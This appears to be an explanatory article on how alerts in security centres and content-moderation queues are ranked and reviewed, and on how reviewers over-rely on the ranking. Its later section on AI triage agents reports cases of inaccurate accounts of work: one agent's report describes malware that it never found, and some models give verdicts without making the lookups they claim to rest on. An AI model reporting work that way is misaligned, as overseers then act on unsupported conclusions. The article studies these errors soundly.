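# Human Review of Machine-Ranked Alerts: How Work Is Divided and When Reviewers Rely Too Much on the Ranking

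## What alert triage is and where people enter it

Alert triage means deciding which automated warnings need attention, how soon, and from whom. An alert is an item that an automated detector has marked, such as a login from an unexpected country, an email that looks like fraud, or a post that may break a platform's rules. Detectors mark far more items than people can examine, so organisations use a second layer of software to score and sort alerts, attach a verdict to some, and close others without human review. People called reviewers judge the rest. How well triage works depends on the software's accuracy and on what reviewers do with its output, including the output that is wrong.

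Security operations centres (SOCs) and social platforms both do this on a large scale. In a SOC, analysts watch an organisation's computers and networks and investigate alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts make the first judgement on an alert, tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that look serious, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders. On a social platform, the reviewers are content moderators, who often work for outside contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

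### One login and one post

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives an example of a suspicious login. One account logs in from Seattle and from Moscow, 1.75 hours apart. No aircraft can cover that distance in that time, so either two people are using the account or something makes one person appear to be in two places. Security staff call this pattern "impossible travel".

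Microsoft sells a detector for impossible travel, which compares the distance between two logins with the time between them. A related detector for "atypical travel" first learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Microsoft says it also ignores obvious innocent causes, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another location and can make an employee in Seattle appear to log in from Moscow.

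Next, Microsoft scores each detection as low, medium or high according to its confidence that an outsider holds the user's credentials. Software can already act at this point. A customer can set a rule that forces a password change at a chosen risk level, and the system can clear a risk by itself, leaving the note "AI confirmed sign-in safe". Low-level detections that nobody handles drop out of the product after six months without a verdict.

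If the login alert stays open, it can reach a queue. Microsoft's Defender portal groups related alerts into an "incident" and gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100. Scores above 85 appear in red, scores from 15 to 85 in orange and scores below 15 in grey.

In the experiment's scenario, a junior analyst then opens the alert and sees the two cities and their login counts: four successes and one failure in Seattle, and eleven successes and three failures in Moscow. The analyst also sees the type of internet provider in each city, the time gap, and the estimated likelihood that the user was on a VPN, here 0%. A playbook gives typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. The analyst either escalates the alert to a senior colleague or dismisses it.

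The analyst's decision is recorded as a label. Microsoft offers administrators three labels for a login. "Confirm compromised" raises the risk to high, which can trigger a forced password reset. "Confirm safe" records a false alarm, and the system should then stop treating similar logins as risky. "Dismiss" is for activity that was unusual but harmless, such as a penetration test the organisation ordered, and similar logins continue to raise alerts. An analyst who wrongly confirms an attacker's login as safe may therefore also weaken detection of similar logins.

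A post follows much the same path. Meta's software checks each post on Facebook or Instagram against the company's rules. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when a violation is "near-certain", and it ranks less certain cases for people to review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that routes those cases to moderators with the right language and subject knowledge. Moderators see posts in an order based on how much harm each could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. A post that almost certainly breaks a minor rule can therefore wait a long time if few people are sharing it.

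The moderator's decision becomes training data for the software. In the European Union it can also become a public record, because the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to file a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The European Commission's *API and Schema* for these statements has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, and the second accepts the value "partially". That value could cover both a moderator who studied the post for ten minutes and one who just clicked "agree" on a model's label.

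Meta's account of the ranking dates from November 2024, and the role of human reviewers is shrinking. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the company would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes systems that make enforcement decisions themselves after the company has compared them with its most experienced reviewers.

### Why most alerts are false

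When a detector flags an item, the result is a true positive if the item is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. When it passes over an item, the result is a false negative if the item is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. Interpreting either one requires the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the whole stream.

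*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000 by the security researcher Axelsson, showed how much the base rate matters. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are worth finding. Axelsson called these assumptions subjective, and better measurements would change the exact figures.

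A hypothetical detector at the installation flags 99% of the intrusion records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

| | Intrusion records | Ordinary records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19.8 | about 1,000 | about 1,020 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | about 998,980 | about 998,980 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 19.8 divided by about 1,020, or just under 2%. Some fifty false alerts surround every true one. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

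precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With a base rate of 0.00002, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Cutting recall from 99% to 70% lowers precision from 1.9% to 1.4%, which an analyst would hardly notice, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value instead raises precision to about 17%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary items, precision reaches 66%. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than that.

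Real attacks are also rare in modern alert queues. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which analysts could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. That rate is worse than it looks next to Axelsson's 20 in a million, which counts raw records, because it covers only the alerts left after detectors have filtered the data.

The precision of each triage stage becomes the base rate for the next. Suppose a second screen, human or machine, examines the 1,020 alerts in the table, keeps 90% of the true ones and lets through 10% of the false ones. About 18 true alerts and 100 false ones go forward, and precision rises to 15%. The second screen also misses two more records, which nobody downstream will see.

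The "Not flagged" row of the table matters as much for human behaviour as the "Flagged" row. Practically all of the records that the detector passes over are harmless. Even if the detector had a recall of only 50%, it would miss ten attack records among roughly 999,000 unflagged ones, so 99.999% of the unflagged records would still be harmless. Reviewers therefore learn from daily experience that unflagged items are fine, whether or not the detector is good at finding attacks.

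### Acting on a wrong alert, missing an absent one

Psychologists who studied pilots and clinicians gave the name automation bias to the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. In their formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Mosier and colleagues describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and name two resulting errors. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's incorrect output, for instance by locking out an employee who was only using a VPN. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

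*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error in people using software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Correct warnings cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without it. They also acted on false warnings, though somewhat less often; the difference between the two kinds of error was statistically significant in only one of three task conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when software labels a case as normal. Experiments with security analysts test the point more directly, since prescribing is a different job from monitoring a network.

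A ranked queue can lead to omission errors even though it does not label any incident as safe. An analyst with time for thirty incidents opens the top thirty and leaves the thirty-first because of its position. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) built the ranking behind Microsoft's Defender queue. Their paper, *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, states that the algorithm ranks incidents by urgency and does not judge whether they are true or false. A low position therefore does not mean that an incident is probably safe, though analysts can easily read it that way. A genuine attack can rank low because its likely impact is small beside the others. More seriously, it can rank low because the model was not trained on that type of evidence, and such evidence adds nothing to the score until a later training run includes it.

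People sometimes treat low scores as final decisions. Zulliger (2026), a practitioner, published a script that marks every incident scoring below 25 as resolved. Microsoft's colour scheme starts the medium band at 15, so the script closes some incidents that Microsoft classes as medium priority. One script doesn't show how common this is, but Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on severity scores among the ways analysts cope with long streams of mostly false alerts.

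Users also rarely rearrange the queue. Freitas and colleagues found that they kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. These are the company's data about its own product, and users who keep the default order may still read every item carefully. But the data do show that the default order largely determines what people see first.

### Who decides what

In the lightest use of software, the machine only sets the order of the alerts and a person makes every decision. People can decide every alert only as long as the queue fits within review capacity, meaning the number of items that the available reviewers can judge in a given time. The queue often exceeds that capacity. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half uninvestigated in many organisations. No one reviews the alerts left at the bottom of the queue,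 so in practice their ranking determines their outcome.

Alternatively, the machine advises on each item. The advice may be a risk level beside a login, a "likely hate speech" label on a post, or a written verdict from a triage agent, an AI system that investigates an alert with tools and gives its reasons. The person still decides, but may follow wrong advice, so commission errors can happen daily. A wrong "benign" label can also lead a reviewer to dismiss an attack that is already open on the screen.

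Finally, the machine may decide some items alone and pass the rest to people, a handover researchers call deferral. In a SOC, deciding alone usually means auto-closing, or dismissing an alert on the machine's verdict with no human check. On platforms, it often means removing content. By September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the preceding six months, and platforms had declared 43% of the decisions fully automated. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must issue these statements when they remove or restrict content, so the 43% excludes every post that software examined and left up, which is where a platform's omission errors would be.

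Real systems combine these methods. The Seattle and Moscow login could be checked for automatic dismissal, then assigned a risk level, then placed in a ranked queue, so "a human reviews our alerts" may describe only the last step of the process.

### Reliance and over-reliance

Reviewers over-rely on a machine when they follow it more often than its accuracy and the available evidence justify. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show over-reliance, and any judgement of it has to take the machine's accuracy into account. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* sets out two benchmarks for a person working with an automated aid, the person alone and the aid alone. The pair usually performs somewhere between the two. When the aid is very reliable, people typically do better with it than they would unaided, but worse than the aid would alone.

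Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 95 of 100 alerts, and an analyst working alone would get 80 right. An analyst who always follows the model gets 95 right. An analyst who overrides it ten times, correcting four of its five errors but reversing six correct verdicts, looks more independent but gets only 93 right. If the model were right on only 60 alerts, an analyst who always followed it would get 20 fewer right than by working alone. The agreement rate is 100% whenever the analyst always follows the model, so it doesn't show whether doing so helped or hurt.

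However, a single accuracy figure can't show how much reviewers should trust the machine. In the queue of 1,020 alerts above, a model that called every alert false would be right 98% of the time and would find no attacks. Reviewers' trust in a flag should depend on the model's precision, while their trust in a "safe" verdict or a low rank should depend on how many attacks the machine passed over and how much damage those attacks could do. To estimate how many attacks it passed over, someone has to review an audit sample, which is a random selection of the unreviewed alerts.

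Evidence about the individual alert also matters. If the model that is right 95 times in 100 labels the Moscow login "safe", its record is a good reason to hesitate before escalating. That reason is weaker once the analyst has seen the 1.75-hour gap and the 0% VPN estimate. Closing the alert without looking at either would be over-reliance, even if the model turned out to be right.

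## How the queue is ordered and what stays unopened

Depending on the software, the top item in a queue may be the one a rule grades as most severe, the one most likely to be harmful, or the one where a minute of review would prevent the most damage. Reviewers need to know which ordering their software uses before they can decide how much weight to give an item's position.

### What a score measures

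Under fixed severity rules, whoever writes a detection rule also gives it a grade, such as low, medium or high, and every alert from that rule gets that grade. An impossible-travel alert might always be "medium", whether the account belongs to an intern or the payroll system's administrator. Such rules need no training data, and an analyst can easily see why an alert got its grade. But the grade includes no estimate of whether a particular alert is real. It also leaves many alerts tied. With three grades and 3,000 alerts a day, at least 1,000 alerts share a grade and are in no particular order.

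Fixed grades may still catch most attacks. According to Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, and nearly 2% did on endpoints such as laptops and servers. Intezer, which sells automated triage, presents this as a serious gap, equal to about 50 missed threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. But about 99% of confirmed incidents started with a higher label, which sounds like a good record for such a crude method. How good it is depends on how many harmless alerts also had higher labels, since rules that graded every alert "high" would catch every incident without helping reviewers decide which alerts to open first.

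A learned probability of harm is more specific to the item. A model trained on past reviewers' decisions estimates how likely each new item is to be harmful. If every item takes equally long to review and the estimates are right, opening items in order of probability finds the largest number of harmful ones. This suits a team that counts what it finds, as many do. In a survey of 444 respondents, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that "number of incidents handled" was the metric SOCs reported most often, for the tenth year in a row. Crowley objects that this number measures how busy a team is, not whether it caught the right threats. Ordering by probability has a similar weakness, because it puts near-certain spam above a possible death threat.

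Expected harm prevented per minute of review takes the damage and the reviewer's time into account as well:

value = probability × severity × expected views ÷ review minutes

Severity is a number on a scale the platform chooses. Expected views are the additional views a post would get if it stayed up. Four invented posts show how much the choice of score matters. Post A is almost certainly spam, B may be a threat, C is probably harassment in a small group, and D is a popular video with a slight chance of containing a call to violence.

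| Post | Probability | Severity | Expected views | Review minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| C | 0.6 | 5 | 200 | 1 | 600 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 20,000 | 4 | 2,500 |

Ordering by probability gives A, C, B, D, while ordering by value gives B, D, A, C. Ordering by severity alone ties B and D for first, followed by C and then A.

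Suppose a reviewer has two minutes. If the queue is ordered by probability, the reviewer opens A and C, removes 1.5 harmful posts on average, and prevents 1,500 units of expected harm. If it is ordered by value, the reviewer opens only B and prevents 10,000 units on average, but B has a four in five chance of being harmless. D, which comes next, has a 19 in 20 chance of being harmless. A reviewer working down a value-ordered queue can therefore expect many harmless posts near the top and should not treat a high position as evidence that a post breaks the rules. Removing B because it came first would probably be a commission error.

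Ordering by value is also sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If D's true probability is 0.01 rather than 0.05, its value falls from 2,500 to 500 and it drops from second place to last. A model can easily make an error of that size on a rare kind of content, and the formula multiplies the error by a high severity and a large audience.

Security teams have no view counts, but they can use the importance of the affected machine or account instead. Many say they do something like this. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 47% of respondents said potential business impact most influences the priority of an incident, while 37% said the severity of the threat does.

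### Facebook's queue in 2021 and 2022

Facebook used the same elements on a large scale. Two papers by its staff describe the review system before the company began shifting this work from outside moderators to AI, so they are best read as history.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator that Facebook used to test changes to its review queues before making them. A user's report or a classifier's flag creates a review task, called a "job", and two reports of the same post can create two jobs. Jobs go into separate queues by language, region, suspected violation and similar attributes. Each reviewer has a list of skills that determines which queues they can work on. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a group of queues, then one queue within it, then the job at the top of that queue.

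A "prioritization formula" sets the order inside each queue, and Makhijani and colleagues list several options. The simplest is first in, first out. Smith's rule, from scheduling theory, ranks jobs by value divided by the time they take, as in the table above. Facebook's own measure, "review value", could draw on predicted views, severity and review time, though Makhijani and colleagues don't disclose a production formula. The software could also reorder jobs as new information came in, so a post that suddenly spread could move up while it waited.

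One of the formulas leaves out the probability of a violation. To monitor fast-spreading posts, Makhijani and colleagues multiplied a post's predicted views by a bonus if classifiers judged it to be about civic matters, health or COVID. With a weight of 4, a post with a 90% chance of being about health would have its predicted views multiplied by 3.6, so with 1,000 predicted views it would rank above an ordinary post with 3,000. In the simulations, larger weights meant that reviewers saw more of the chosen topics and less of the widely seen content overall. A moderate weight achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those topics, with a modest loss in coverage of widely seen content. A high rank in such a queue reflects the company's priorities and the size of the audience, so it isn't evidence that a post breaks the rules.

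Separate queues are necessary when few reviewers read Thai or Urdu, but they make ranks hard to compare. A post worth 900 units a minute might wait behind hundreds of others in one language while reviewers of another language open posts worth 50. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that keeping a queue for every type of post wastes capacity. They propose pooling posts that take a similar time to review, but pooling can't remove the language barrier.

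Facebook also had to rank the queues against one another. If reviewers always take jobs from the most important queue, a lower queue that shares those reviewers may get none of their time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated one market with 51 queues in three groups, here called X, Y and Z, with most of the valuable jobs in X and Z. They compared a strict order, in which reviewers finished X before Y and Y before Z, with a split that sent 60% of requests for work to X and Z together and 40% to Y. The strict order produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all of their time went to X. With more reviewers, the split did better because valuable jobs in Z no longer had to wait for Y to empty.

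Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how Meta, Facebook's parent company, later scored individual posts. They call their measure "integrity value":

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The predicted severity of an unreviewed post already reflects the chance that it is harmless, because harmless posts have a severity of zero. The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from falling to the bottom of the queue. Meta doesn't publish the constant's size, but if 1,000 is added to each post's views in the earlier example, the values become 6,000 for B, 3,600 for C, 2,625 for D and 1,800 for A. The harassment in a small group moves from last to second.

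The severity predictions came from many "risk models". Some had learned from reviewers' past decisions, and others were handwritten rules that looked for particular phrases. A score of 0.7 could mean very different things depending on the model, so sorting by raw scores would have moved posts up the queue if they were scored by whichever model gave the highest numbers. Meta's software therefore calibrated the scores by comparing each model's past scores with the severity that reviewers had found, then rescaling new scores to match. It gave each post the highest of its rescaled scores. It updated the calibration every five minutes and gave older decisions less weight.

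Calibration needs reviewers' decisions, but reviewers only decide on posts that already rank high enough to be opened. A new model with good but low scores might never be tested. Meta therefore used a contextual bandit, a method that learns from the results of its own choices and sometimes chooses an uncertain option to learn about it. The bandit added a margin to a model's scores when few reviewed posts supported them. Avadhanula and colleagues give the example of people using otherwise innocent emojis to racially abuse Black footballers after a European Championship final. Meta quickly built a model for those emojis in posts about football, and the bandit learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it.

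Meta tested the bandit against its previous ranking model for twelve days in August 2021, on more than two million jobs. Integrity value rose by 13% with the same review capacity. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the older model would have needed about 780,000 more hours of human review a year to match the bandit. Integrity value is Meta's own measure and uses the company's predictions of future views. The test did not measure how carefully reviewers judged the posts they received.

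### Backlogs and the cost of waiting

Even a very large workforce reviews only a small part of what is posted on a platform. Avadhanula and colleagues report that in December 2021 about 15,000 reviewers examined more than two million items a day, or roughly 133 each. Lykouris and Weng cite a figure of 60 billion Facebook posts a month for 2023. Together, these figures suggest that people reviewed about one post in a thousand. Most of the others were harmless and needed no review, but which posts people saw depended on the ranking.

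Delays grow sharply even before a team runs out of time. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, reviewers had 1,660 hours available for 1,601 hours of work, and a job took 189 seconds on average from arrival to decision. A proposed change increased the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, which cut spare time from 59 hours to 7 and raised the average to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long. Jobs arrive in bursts, and a team with almost no spare time can't clear one burst before the next arrives.

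When alerts arrive faster than a team can review them, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and can review 1,200. If analysts work in order of arrival, they open every alert eventually, but with a growing delay. By the end of the tenth day they have reached only the alerts from the fourth, and an attacker could have done a great deal in those six days.

Ranking solves that problem for the top alerts, but reviewers may never open those ranked lower. They won't reach an alert that ranks 1,500th on the day it arrives, and if volumes and scores stay much the same, about 1,500 new alerts will rank above it every day after that. An adversary who understands this may aim for a low rank instead of trying to avoid detection altogether.

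Adding credit for waiting time can prevent items from being stuck forever. For reports that needed a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues tried this formula:

priority = probability of escalation + α × commit(t)

The function commit(t) rises with the time a job has waited, and α sets how much waiting counts. If commit(t) were the number of hours waited and α were 0.05, a report with an escalation probability of 0.1 that had waited 16 hours would rank equal to a new one with a probability of 0.9. In the simulations, a larger α meant that fewer reports missed their deadline, but the reports that did need escalation waited longer. Giving credit for waiting doesn't increase the number of alerts reviewers can handle, so in an overloaded queue each old alert that gets reviewed because of it displaces a newer one. Lykouris and Weng instead propose that software send fewer borderline posts to reviewers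 when the queue is already long.

How quickly an item does harm also matters. Suppose post A from the earlier example will collect its 1,000 views within an hour, while D will collect its 20,000 over ten days. Reviewing D first leaves A up for four more minutes and allows about 60 units of expected harm, while reviewing A first leaves D up for one more minute and allows less than one unit. A should therefore come first, even though D has the higher value per minute. Meta's software took this approach, and Avadhanula and colleagues describe ranking posts by the estimated rate at which their integrity value was changing. Putting A first assumes that reviewers will get to both posts. If they have time for only one, D is the better choice.

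In a SOC, the harm from waiting depends on how fast an intruder moves. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI triage. Alerts waited an average of 55 minutes (median 23) before an analyst picked them up, and a thorough investigation took another 75 minutes on average. Kohgadai compares these times with an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders need 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they enter to others. By that comparison, an analyst could judge the right alert correctly and still be too late to confine the attack to one machine.

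### From ranking to attacks found

A system that relies on people to confirm attacks can miss one because nobody opened the alert or because someone opened it and dismissed it. A simple identity separates the two:

system recall = share of harmful items within reach × share of those that reviewers catch

An alert is "within reach" if it ranks high enough for the available reviewers to open it. Suppose 30 of the SOC's 3,000 daily alerts are real attacks, and the ranking places 27 of them (90%) among the 1,200 that analysts open. If analysts catch 85% of the attacks they see, system recall is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, about 23 of the 30 attacks. In random order, only 12 attacks would be within reach on average, and the same analysts would catch about 10.

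Of the seven attacks missed in the ranked queue, three were among the 1,800 unopened alerts, and analysts opened about four but failed to identify them. Doubling the capacity to 2,400 alerts would therefore help analysts find at most two or three more attacks. Raising their catch rate from 85% to 95% would find nearly three more without extra staff. If the queue were in random order, doubling the capacity would find about ten more. As the ranking improves, a team gains less by reading further down the queue, and its results depend more on careful judgement near the top.

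The two shares can affect each other if reviewers let the rank influence their verdicts. Suppose 20 of the 27 attacks are among the first 400 alerts, where analysts are attentive and catch 90%. The other seven are among the next 800, where analysts expect nothing and catch 70%. They still find about 23 attacks, or 85% overall, but that average doesn't show the lower catch rate further down the queue. Extra capacity would then help even less than the identity suggests, because analysts would take the additional alerts least seriously. Hurrying has a similar effect, since a team that spends less time on each alert can open more of them but may miss more of the attacks it opens.

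The identity only covers attacks that set off an alert. If the detectors flagged 30 of 40 attacks, finding 23 of those 30 means the organisation caught 57% of all 40. The identity also counts every attack equally, so a ranking by value could score worse on recall and still prevent more damage. Nobody knows that 27 of the 30 attacks were within reach until someone examines an audit sample of the unopened alerts. A triage agent can investigate alerts that no person would have reached, but its wrong verdicts also reduce recall.

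### How many alerts security teams leave unopened

Published figures for the share of alerts that go unopened range from about a quarter to almost two thirds. Most are respondents' own estimates, not counts from system logs, and most come from companies that would benefit if the problem looked large.

Fuchs cites the 2025 SOC survey by SANS, a security training institute, for both the "nearly half" mentioned earlier and the claim that two thirds of teams can't keep pace with their alerts. But neither figure appears in the survey's published report, Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, and Crowley's 2026 report gives no share of uninvestigated alerts either. The figures may come from survey answers that the report left out. "Nearly half" is weak evidence until someone shows where it came from, and TandemTrace, which sells AI triage, sponsored Fuchs's paper.

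Prophet Security and Vectra AI both sell triage products. SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* reports the results of Prophet's 2025 survey, and Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) adds the daily alert volume. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners and managers worldwide, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports the main numbers. Crogl, which also sells AI to security teams, commissioned a fourth survey from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and CIO Dive describes it.

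| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | 960 on average | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | mean near 1,000, median about 100 | mean 28%, median 22% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |

Prophet's figure fell from 40% to 28% in a year, but this doesn't show that teams improved, because the two surveys may have reached quite different organisations. The 2025 respondents all worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. Vectra's respondents reported 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, and still left 63% of them unaddressed.

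An average across organisations can also understate the share of alerts that go uninvestigated. If nine small organisations each get 100 alerts a day and leave 20% uninvestigated, and one large organisation gets 9,000 and leaves 60%, the average organisation leaves 24% uninvestigated, but 56% of all alerts go uninvestigated. In Prophet's 2026 survey, the mean alert volume is also about ten times the median, so its 28% could be accurate as an average across organisations and still understate the share of all alerts. That might explain part of the gap between Prophet's figure and Vectra's.

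It is also unclear what respondents count as investigating an alert. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in the Ponemon survey had seven people to handle its 4,330 daily alerts. Investigating 37% of them means about 1,600 a day, or 230 per person, which leaves two minutes for each alert in an eight-hour day. Respondents to Prophet's survey put a thorough investigation at 75 minutes, and at that pace seven people would complete about 45 a day, or 1% of the total. Fuchs calculates that even ten minutes for each of 4,500 alerts would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. Either software did most of the investigating at the organisations Ponemon surveyed, or people checked many of the "investigated" alerts only briefly.

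Some alerts never enter these figures because the team has switched off the rule that would have produced them. In Prophet's 2025 survey, 57% of companies said they suppressed detection rules to reduce the load. In 2026, 40% of respondents said they had turned off a rule, or might, because they lacked the capacity to investigate its alerts. Turning off a rule that has never found anything can be sensible, but it also makes the uninvestigated share look smaller.

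The consequences of leaving alerts unopened are even harder to measure than the share left unopened, because people learn that an unopened alert mattered only if the problem comes to light some other way. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to involve a risk to customer data, a threat of downtime or a disruption to the business. For 34%, this had happened at least three times in twelve months.

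## AI agents that investigate alerts and the errors they make

A team that can open only 1,200 of its 3,000 daily alerts could have triage agents investigate the rest. These agents use language models to choose their searches and write their reports. They sometimes dismiss real attacks, and a detailed report can make a wrong verdict look well supported.

### From alert to verdict

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent they built and ran in a large university's SOC. When an analyst gives it a ticket number, the agent retrieves the alert and checks any outside address against reputation services, which keep records of addresses and files linked to attacks. It then searches the SOC's logs for the internal machine that contacted the address. The logs give only a temporary network address, so the agent looks up which device held that address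 at the time and who owns the device.

The agent chooses each query after seeing the result of the last one, a pattern known as ReAct. Once it has enough information, it writes a report with an assessment, a recommended action and screenshots of the pages it consulted. Its tools can only read data, so a failed investigation wastes time but changes nothing in the SOC's systems.

One alert concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a public service for looking up its own internet address. The service is harmless, but some data-stealing malware also uses it, so a detection rule fired. The alert linked to a page about one such malware sample, only as background. The agent found no matching process on the computer, but its report described the malware as if it were present. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

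A classifier would have calculated a probability from a fixed set of inputs, such as the rule and the destination address. That would have prevented it from mistaking a background link for evidence, but also from looking up the computer's processes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that a bare label is fast but gives analysts no reasoning to check. An analyst reading the agent's report could see that the malware claim conflicted with the process search, but this doesn't show whether analysts usually notice such conflicts.

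An agent's written reasons help only if the agent did the work they describe. Elastic, which sells security software, found that some models called a file malicious or harmless without looking it up. Elastic therefore records every tool call in its tests and scores an answer at most 6 out of 10 if the necessary calls are missing.

### Dividing an investigation among agents

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among agents by role. An orchestrator agent runs the process. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and picks one or more of seven workflows, and an evidence agent for each workflow queries logs, user records and device records. A reasoning agent then compares the findings and writes the report. The Seattle and Moscow login would go to the impossible-travel workflow, which calls for action if two logins are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for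 the journey.

CORTEX escalates an alert if any of its workflows finds a reason to. Suppose two workflows examine each alert, and each misses 20% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless alerts. If their errors are independent, both will miss 4% of attacks, but at least one will raise a false alarm on 19% of harmless alerts. If both rely on the same incomplete log, they will tend to miss the same attacks, and the combined miss rate will stay closer to 20%.

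In a test on investigations from real SOCs, CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It took 152 seconds per alert, compared with the single agent's 45. Wei and colleagues define the false-positive rate in terms of alerts that the system called non-actionable, so it is unclear what the 14.2% counts. They also don't report what share of the alerts needing action CORTEX caught (its recall). Its F1 score for those alerts, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, which is compatible with any recall from 64% to 100%. Several of the authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

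### Fourteen misses in 475 attacks

Amazon Web Services tested its own agent in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which took 129 incident patterns from security response records and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts. Of the 794 resulting cases, 475 were real attacks and 319 were false alarms. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, wrongly escalating 85. The paper's breakdown by attack type also shows 14 misses, but it implies that the agent rejected only about 69% of the false alarms and wrongly escalated about 100.

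Begimher and colleagues compare these results with figures for human analysts, who they say detect 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute the figures to "SOC operational data" without citing a source, and they did not test analysts on the 794 cases. Detection rates are especially hard to measure from operational data, because the SOC would have to know how many real incidents its analysts had dismissed. The comparison is weak evidence that the agent detects more attacks than people do.

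Attacks also made up 60% of the test cases, far more than in a real queue, so about 84% of the agent's escalations were correct. In the SOC with 3,000 daily alerts and 30 attacks, an agent with the same error rates would escalate about 29 attacks and 790 false alarms a day. Analysts with time for 1,200 alerts could review all of these, but only about one in 28 would be an attack. The agent would dismiss the other roughly 2,180 alerts, including about one attack.

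An agent can also reach a correct verdict without investigating fully. Engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigator should find beyond those in the alert. For attacks involving malicious files, the agent found only 18% of these facts. Its only activity log was Amazon's CloudTrail, which records actions in a cloud account but not what runs inside a machine. The agent also rejected only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files, its worst result for any attack type.

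### When a search finds nothing

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied how agents come to dismiss attacks. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded logs from an attack scenario through a live log-search system. Their sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. They tried five approaches, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

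| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 91 |
| ReAct | Chooses each call after seeing the last result, up to five | 116 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own verdict | 115 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 158 |

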